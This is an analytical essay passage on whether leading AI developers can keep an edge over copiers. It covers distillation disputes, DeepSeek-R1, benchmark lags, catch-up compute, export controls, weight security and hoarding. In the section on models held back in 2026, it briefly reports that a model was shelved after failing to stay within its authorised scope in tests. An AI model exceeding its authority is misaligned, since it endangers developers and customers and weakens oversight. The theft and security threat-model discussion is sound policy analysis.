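In September, Anthropic reported distillation on a larger scale in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which it said had added an instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. It attributed 12.1 million exchanges over fourteen days in July to DeepSeek, and said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their own users' requests to Claude. All these figures depend on Anthropic's own judgement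 of who was behind each account.

The American government took the companies' side. In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to share intelligence with them and to look at ways of holding the distillers to account. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports his claim that the copies match the originals on "select benchmarks", which doesn't mean they match in general. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

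In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six developers and says that distillation is the core of their strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, the business magazine Caixin (2026) reported. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's architecture. At least one American company has reportedly used distillation too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

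Accounts differ on how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

Better safeguards against distillation have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This indirect evidence suggests that distillation had helped both companies a good deal. But a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, so the cause of any later delays will be hard to identify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US curbs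 on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that losing access to the outputs of American models mostly affects the refinement of existing models, whereas losing compute affects the long initial training of new ones.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME math problems, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. It published a few complete chains of reasoning, but users saw only summaries. It did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards, the training data or the size of the model.

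DeepSeek already had part of what it needed. In February 2024 it had published a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a score *r*. Training then strengthens or weakens answer *i* in proportion to

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*.

If four of sixteen answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct answer gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Older methods usually trained a second large model to predict how well an answer would score. DeepSeek's method doesn't need that model, which saves compute.

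DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. It published R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full o1.

DeepSeek mainly had to work out for itself what to reward. Many researchers had guessed that OpenAI scored every step of the reasoning, or searched through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well at scale. It did better with simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer in the right format. A first version, R1-Zero, learned this way without worked examples of reasoning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its writing was hard to follow and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand readable examples.

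There are grounds to suspect that DeepSeek also distilled o1. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, described R1 as the product of a distillation attack. The advisory says much the same, but its list of the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and its base model, V3, is weak evidence about the original R1. The list omits o1 and includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after R1's release in January 2025, so it may refer to later versions of R1 and V3.

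DeepSeek has said that it did not train R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, though the web pages it used to train V3 contained some text written by other companies' models. This is fairly believable, because other groups soon got similar results on a smaller scale using the published recipe for R1-Zero. On the day DeepSeek announced R1, Moonshot also announced a reasoning model trained with simple rewards. Distilled data could still have improved V3 or supplied some of the starting examples for R1.

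The most valuable thing that passed from OpenAI to DeepSeek was probably the knowledge that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning works. DeepSeek may have been working on the problem before September, so the research may have taken longer than the 130 days.

### How much cheaper is imitation?

All of this supports the premise that imitation costs less than discovery, but it is much harder to say how much less. Anthropic says that distillation takes "a fraction of the time" and cost of independent development, but gives no number. OpenAI has not said what it spent on finding o1's method. DeepSeek says it spent $294,000 on computing to turn V3 into R1, on top of about $5.6 million to train V3. The American agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself says the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments.

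DeepSeek's paper on R1 comes closest to a controlled comparison of copying and learning by trial, for models with 32 billion parameters. The company put one of Alibaba's models of that size through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model then solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. Training a similar model on R1's answers took much less computing and gave the 72.6% mentioned above, but this was possible only because somebody had already trained R1.

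A follower saves some money just by waiting. The cost of replicating GPT-3 fell substantially in two years, and Cottier's *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* attributes this to cheaper computing as well as to published information and free software. Even a laboratory that rediscovered everything on its own in 2022 would have had the cheaper computing.

In a 1981 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues measured the cost of imitating 48 new products in older industries, including chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation.

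The discount may well be larger in AI, because much of the cost of discovery is trial and error. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of that money went on the final training runs of released models. A follower that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the others, but it still has to pay for its own final run.

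## How far behind the best systems are their rivals?

Copying the best AI systems cheaply keeps power spread out only if rivals can also do it quickly. Estimates from 2026 put the closest rivals from two to nine months behind.

The most widely quoted figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind at hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months across a range of subjects. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests are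 used and how scores are converted into months.

### How a score becomes a lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch takes the best one available on each day of the period and finds the last date when the best model of any kind scored no higher. The lag for that day is the number of days since then, and Epoch averages these daily lags.

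Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag is over eight months if we count from GPT-5's release in August 2025, so it depends on whether we count from when the leader reaches a level or from when it passes that level. After release, the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model.

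Epoch's main figure, an average lag of four months, uses a more lenient rule because the scores are uncertain. The range around Kimi K2.6's score, for example, runs from about 148 to 159. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must simply have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

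The longer figure, six months, is probably the fairer summary of Epoch AI's data for early 2026. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months.

CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

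*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The American model with the closest score was GPT-5, which is about eight months older.

UK AISI compared models directly on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.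 DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, which is not included in the headline range. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and how far behind it appears depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with GPT-5.2 overall. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) looked for the first closed model to score at least as high as GLM-5.2 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

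| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| British short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| American tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| British simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

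### Do public benchmarks flatter followers?

The shortest lag in the table comes from the model's own developer. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it included some whose problems developers can't study in advance. On one of these, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, the two models were within three points of each other.

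Part of the explanation is that the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the strong models, which all score above 95%. Developers may also train towards well-known tests. Z.ai presented GLM-5.2 as close to the newest Claude models at coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro, which came out almost two months earlier.

The post *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks more generally and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's figure of four months would give CAISI's figure of eight, though this may be a coincidence.

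Private tests, by contrast, can underestimate Chinese models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. This can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. The British institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

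In July 2026, reports on Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave very different impressions of how it compared with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 did less well on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

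A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented the two government institutes' own results. The institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choosing in an average of 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. On the simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Both sets of results can be right, because designing a page that users like and breaking into a browser are different skills, but the browser results matter more for judging who could overpower whom.

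Some comparisons measure the gap in benchmark scores rather than time. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, with 81.1 points against 83.4. To turn that into months, we would have to know how fast the top score is rising. The gap also depends on the index. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that by late November the best Chinese model had 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against the leader's 65.

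It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing, because the tests differ too much to show a trend. Epoch's average rose slightly between its two periods. The British institute's range for hacking fell from 6–10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in July 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new figure of 6–7 months for hacking, based on GLM-5.3, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

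### Who is keeping up?

The top companies are much closer to each other. On Epoch AI's scores, the lead recently changed hands four times in under four months. Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it to GPT-5.2 in December. It regained the lead on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost it again two weeks later to GPT-5.4 Pro. Earlier leads could last longer. On the same scores, OpenAI led from September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it at the end of March 2025.

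Some of these changes may be noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's best model, and the uncertainty range around its score was ten points wide. But that uncertainty also supports the multipolar side, because it means the leader was often not clearly ahead of the runner-up.

A rich company can also recover after falling behind. Meta reorganised its AI research in 2025 after disappointing results, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark. Epoch AI gave Muse Spark a score of 155.1, almost the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from two months earlier.

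However, these companies are all American, and so is every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The leading edge of AI looks multipolar if we count companies, but only one state has led, with one rival several months behind and no other state close.

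Most people and organisations are even further behind. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the best models.

### Catch-up progress

One reason followers stay within reach is that old results get cheaper to match. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* every year, a follower that can spend a fraction *f* of the leader's original training compute can match that level after

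*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years.

The wait for a follower with a tenth of the compute depends heavily on *g*.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the leader's compute |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

These four rates come from published estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch's central estimate is about 6 times a year, with a wide range. An older, much-cited estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is 3 times a year.

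The higher estimate includes post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model skills such as reasoning. Ho and colleagues looked mostly at the main run. The MIRI researcher also fitted a line through only the models that used training compute most efficiently, so the result describes the best followers rather than the typical one.

Some of the apparent progress may also be a measurement artefact. Recent models often use more compute to answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. If developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, those models seem to have been trained more efficiently than they were. Distillation has a similar effect, because the student model's training compute doesn't include what someone else used to train the teacher model.

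These numbers vary widely depending on which two models are compared. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. If V4 Pro matches GPT-5, as CAISI found, the compute needed for that level of performance fell almost sevenfold in eight and a half months, or about 15 times a year. Comparing xAI's Grok 4 with Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher half a year later on about a ninetieth of the compute, gives a rate of more than 3,000 times a year. Grok 4 had probably used far more compute than its score required, so almost any later model looks efficient beside it.

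Statistical methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Its author also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a follower that can buy or distil good data may catch up without learning much about how the leader works.

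China's lag behind the United States is surprisingly short on any of these estimates. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months, and says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. A follower with a sixteenth of the compute would need about eight months to catch up even on the estimate of 60 times a year, and over eighteen months on the estimate of 6 times. The comparison is crude, because a country doesn't train one model with all its chips. Still, Chinese developers have either concentrated their compute very well or had a lot of help from American models.

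When catching up is cheap, last year's abilities become common. The leader keeps its lead, because it can use the same improvements with more compute and is already working on new abilities.

### How much ability fits into a few months?

A short lag can mean a large difference in capability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the same scale. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. In the spring of 2026, the gap corresponded to a lag of roughly eight months. It is an average over subjects that included mathematics, where there was hardly any gap.

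The same time lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI calculates that since September 2024 the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, while models that don't reason before answering have gained only 6. A follower six months behind would trail by 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one.

Measured lags also show only how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. A rival that feels threatened needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's present level, and the two times are equal only if leader and follower both keep up a steady pace. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute cautioned that its measured lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

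Release dates also don't show what laboratories already have. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and leading companies sometimes don't release their best models at all. Epoch AI says its figures may understate the gap for this reason. Trailing companies have unreleased models too, but those that compete by giving models away have less reason to hold them back.

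### Is a lag of months short enough?

The best evidence for the copying argument is that no lead has lasted. Since 2023, rivals with money and chips have matched each level on Epoch's index within months, and China's longest lag was a little over a year. This evidence covers only a few years and only released models, but within those limits it supports the premise that advances reach rivals quickly.

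The measured lag is weaker evidence that copying is what keeps rivals this close, because it can't separate copying from a follower's own research. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, better defences against extraction should lengthen the lag. Ahmed reports that American chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap, now between three and six months, to as many as nine.

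Whether rivals catch up in time depends on the kind of power the leader is building. A six-month lead is short compared with the years it takes to build drone factories or a missile defence, so the premise that rivals will catch up in time looks fairly safe there at the present pace. It looks much less safe for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed model at hacking, so that model's owner could probably have done the same in the spring, when no open model was that capable.

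## What can a leader do to stop copying, and what cannot be copied?

While AI companies have so far sold access to most of what they build, their rivals have stayed within months of them. A leader could instead keep its advances for its own use, which is called hoarding. A leak also can't remove the leader's advantage in chips, electricity and data centres, which anyone who copies a model still needs to run it.

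### Ways to hoard

The mildest form of hoarding is keeping methods secret. If a company publishes no papers and shares no code, rivals have to work out its techniques themselves. But this doesn't stop staff from leaving with what they know, or rivals from distilling its models.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that weights are easier than ideas to protect from theft. An engineer can remember a model's architecture (its structure before training), and many people need to know it. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. A company can therefore give its staff an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it, and can watch for large transfers. The report sorts defences into five levels by the attackers they should stop.

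| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Few companies seem to be near the top of this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. If so, a state that made stealing weights a priority could probably get them from most companies. RAND adds that selling access to a model makes it harder to protect, since a company can't easily isolate a model that customers expect to reach online at any time.

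A company can restrict a model's release by giving it only to selected customers, or by giving it to everyone with some abilities blocked. This makes distillation much harder. The thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February would be difficult to hide among a few dozen approved organisations. Rivals still learn that the ability exists, though, so they know what is worth working on.

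If a company uses its model only internally, outsiders can't distill it, and if the company also says nothing about the model, rivals don't learn what is possible. The company can also isolate its servers, which makes the weights harder to steal. It is then hardest to stop departing staff from taking what they know to rivals, and to stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently.

### Models held back in 2026

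In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, including its close competitor Google, so that they could repair their own systems first.

OpenAI was less restrictive with GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

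The stated aim in all three cases was safety, and the details mostly support that. A company trying to keep an advantage in hacking would be unlikely to share it with Google. A model that exceeds its authority endangers its developer as well as customers, and OpenAI gave up a product by shelving it. But whatever the motive, rivals couldn't distil abilities they had no access to, while Anthropic and OpenAI could go on using those abilities.

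### What hoarding costs

Customers' money pays for the next round of research and chips, so a company that doesn't sell access to its model has less to spend than an equally capable rival that does. It also loses users, who report failures and build products around the model. Those users will probably go to a competitor, even if its model is six months older.

Investors or a parent company can cover the losses for a while, as Google's parent did for years with DeepMind. This gets harder if AI makes the rest of the industry grow quickly. Suppose a backer can match the spending of a rival that sells its products, and the rival's revenue then triples every year. After two years, the same backing is only a ninth of what the rival can spend.

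A leader can avoid much of this cost by withholding only its best model. If the nearest rival trails by six months, the leader can sell the model it finished six months ago and still match anything else on the market. It loses only the extra money that customers would have paid for the newest one. It can also sell what the model produces, such as drugs or chip designs, without selling access to the model. Google does something similar with its search engine, which anyone can use without seeing how it ranks pages.

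Governments can fund a secret project with taxes instead of sales. If AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue grows too, so the project can keep up with competitors that sell their technology. Long-term hoarding is therefore more plausible for a government than for a company on its own.

### Would automated research stop the leaks?

Secrets now leak mostly through people. Hundreds of researchers may know how a leading model works, and some of them change jobs, talk too freely or spy. If AI systems did the research, only a handful of people might need to know the methods, and a foreign agency could not place a human spy in a team of AI agents. Any remaining leaks might come too late to be useful. If AI made research 100 times as fast, the leader would make 25 years of progress at the old pace in the three months a rival spent understanding a stolen design.

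That calculation assumes that people do the copying. A rival with its own AI researchers could copy the design faster. If they work 10 times as fast as people, the three months shrink to nine days, in which the leader makes progress that would have taken about two and a half years at the old pace. The rival is still behind, but by much less, and the gap depends on how good its own AI systems already are.

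Automation would also make theft more rewarding. A thief that stole the weights of an automated researcher would get a research staff it could copy onto every suitable chip it owned, rather than the product it would get from an ordinary model. The few remaining employees would include server technicians, who might be able to reach the weights without understanding the research. So automation would probably slow the steady leak of ideas but give states a much stronger reason to attempt one large theft. Whether automation helped the leader would then depend largely on how close the leader's security was to level 5.

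### Equal models, unequal numbers of copies

Suppose a theft succeeds, so two actors hold the same model weights. One has 500,000 chips and the other has 100,000, and each copy of the model needs 10 chips to run. The larger actor can run 50,000 copies and the smaller one 10,000. On work that divides easily, such as searching software for flaws, the larger actor gets five times as much done.

Research is harder to divide among copies, because they duplicate one another's work and some experiments must wait for others' results. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the larger actor, with five times the compute, works √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. Starting from identical models, it makes as much progress in a year as the smaller actor would in 27 months, which leaves the smaller actor 15 months behind at its own pace. If the smaller actor could steal the latest weights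 every three months, it would never be more than about four months behind. A follower with fewer chips therefore has to keep copying to stay close.

The smaller actor might still be able to defend its networks with 10,000 copies, if defence doesn't require as many copies as the attacker has. Running a few copies is also cheap. RAND's 2024 report put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1 million would have paid for at least 200 billion tokens. Theft could therefore give many actors a dangerous ability that none of them could use on the leader's scale.

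### Who has the compute?

The five-to-one ratio in the example matches an estimate of the balance of AI computing power between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that China's share has fallen.

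Counting by owner makes the gap look wider. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, though the figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so including the central estimate for smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 9%.

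Neither count measures who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large clusters are available remotely through cloud services, and that Chinese companies have rented computing time in other countries.

No single American project controls 72% of the world's compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's supply is used outside the leading laboratories. One project would have the American advantage only if the government or a merger combined these resources.

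All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. He thinks the countries behind the United States and China may never catch up if building models still requires enormous computing power and AI begins to improve itself. He also warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute. A state that has downloaded an open-weight model would keep it, but could still lose access to the rented chips that run it.

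China can't quickly make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The data centre has 7% of the capacity of the largest US AI data centre.

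Memory is the tightest limit at the moment, but not the only one. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of suitable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip is less powerful. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that developers need for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Still, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some.

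The American chip supply is vulnerable too, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade around Taiwan would stop most of the leader's supply of new chips.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It bars Nvidia from selling China its two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin. In January 2026, American officials began to consider sales of the older H200 case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25% tariff and a limit of half the quantity Nvidia ships to American customers.

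Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. China's government has also limited imports because it wants companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so those chips had roughly seven times the computing power of the Horinger data centre.

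Until November, Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers. (The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency in charge, now claims that its rules had prohibited this since 2023.)

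The rule that took effect on 19 November targets such rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its main test. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

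American policy may change again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced. In the same week, he said he would forbid American companies from building data centres abroad, though TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* notes that he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

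### Have the controls widened the lag?

The catch-up formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the controls should delay a follower. If they halve the compute a follower can use, it needs another ln(2)/ln(*g*) years to match the leader, where *g* is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level falls each year. That adds almost five months if *g* is 6, three months if it is 16 and two months if it is 60.

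An effect of that size would be hard to detect. China's measured lag has varied by more than that since 2023, and no comparable measurements exist from before the controls began. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Smuggled chips may have made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

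China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in an open market. The Chinese government's import limits also reduce their supply. The chip shortage may have pushed Chinese developers to train more efficiently and to make domestic chips work, which would offset part of its effect.

Supporters of the controls rely mostly on forecasts. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, and argues that this would help its laboratories close the gap. The supply estimate is fairly easy to defend, but the effect on the gap is harder to establish because Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders with far less compute.

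The controls probably do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run than to delay its best model. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that growth continued for another year and China added no compute, China's share would fall from about 10% to 3%. If US compute grew at the world's pace, the United States would go from having about seven times as much compute as China to about 24 times as much, even if Chinese developers copied every new model the day it appeared.

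## Do coordination costs keep any single project from outgrowing the rest?

A project that stopped its rivals from copying and owned most of the chips would still have to coordinate its workers. According to the coordination-costs argument, each worker added to a project contributes less than the one before, because communication, supervision and conflicting aims take up more of everyone's time. One large project therefore produces less than many independent projects with the same total staff, and can't outgrow the rest of the world. Most of the theory comes from economists studying why companies stop growing and engineers studying why big projects finish late.

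### Why one firm doesn't do everything

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids much of this by hiring people who agree to follow instructions within certain limits. This raises the question of why one big firm doesn't carry out all production.

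Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. As a firm grows, each extra activity becomes harder to manage, and managers with more to oversee make worse use of the firm's resources. Some inputs also become more expensive, partly because many people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. AI companies already have to pay more for staff. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million.

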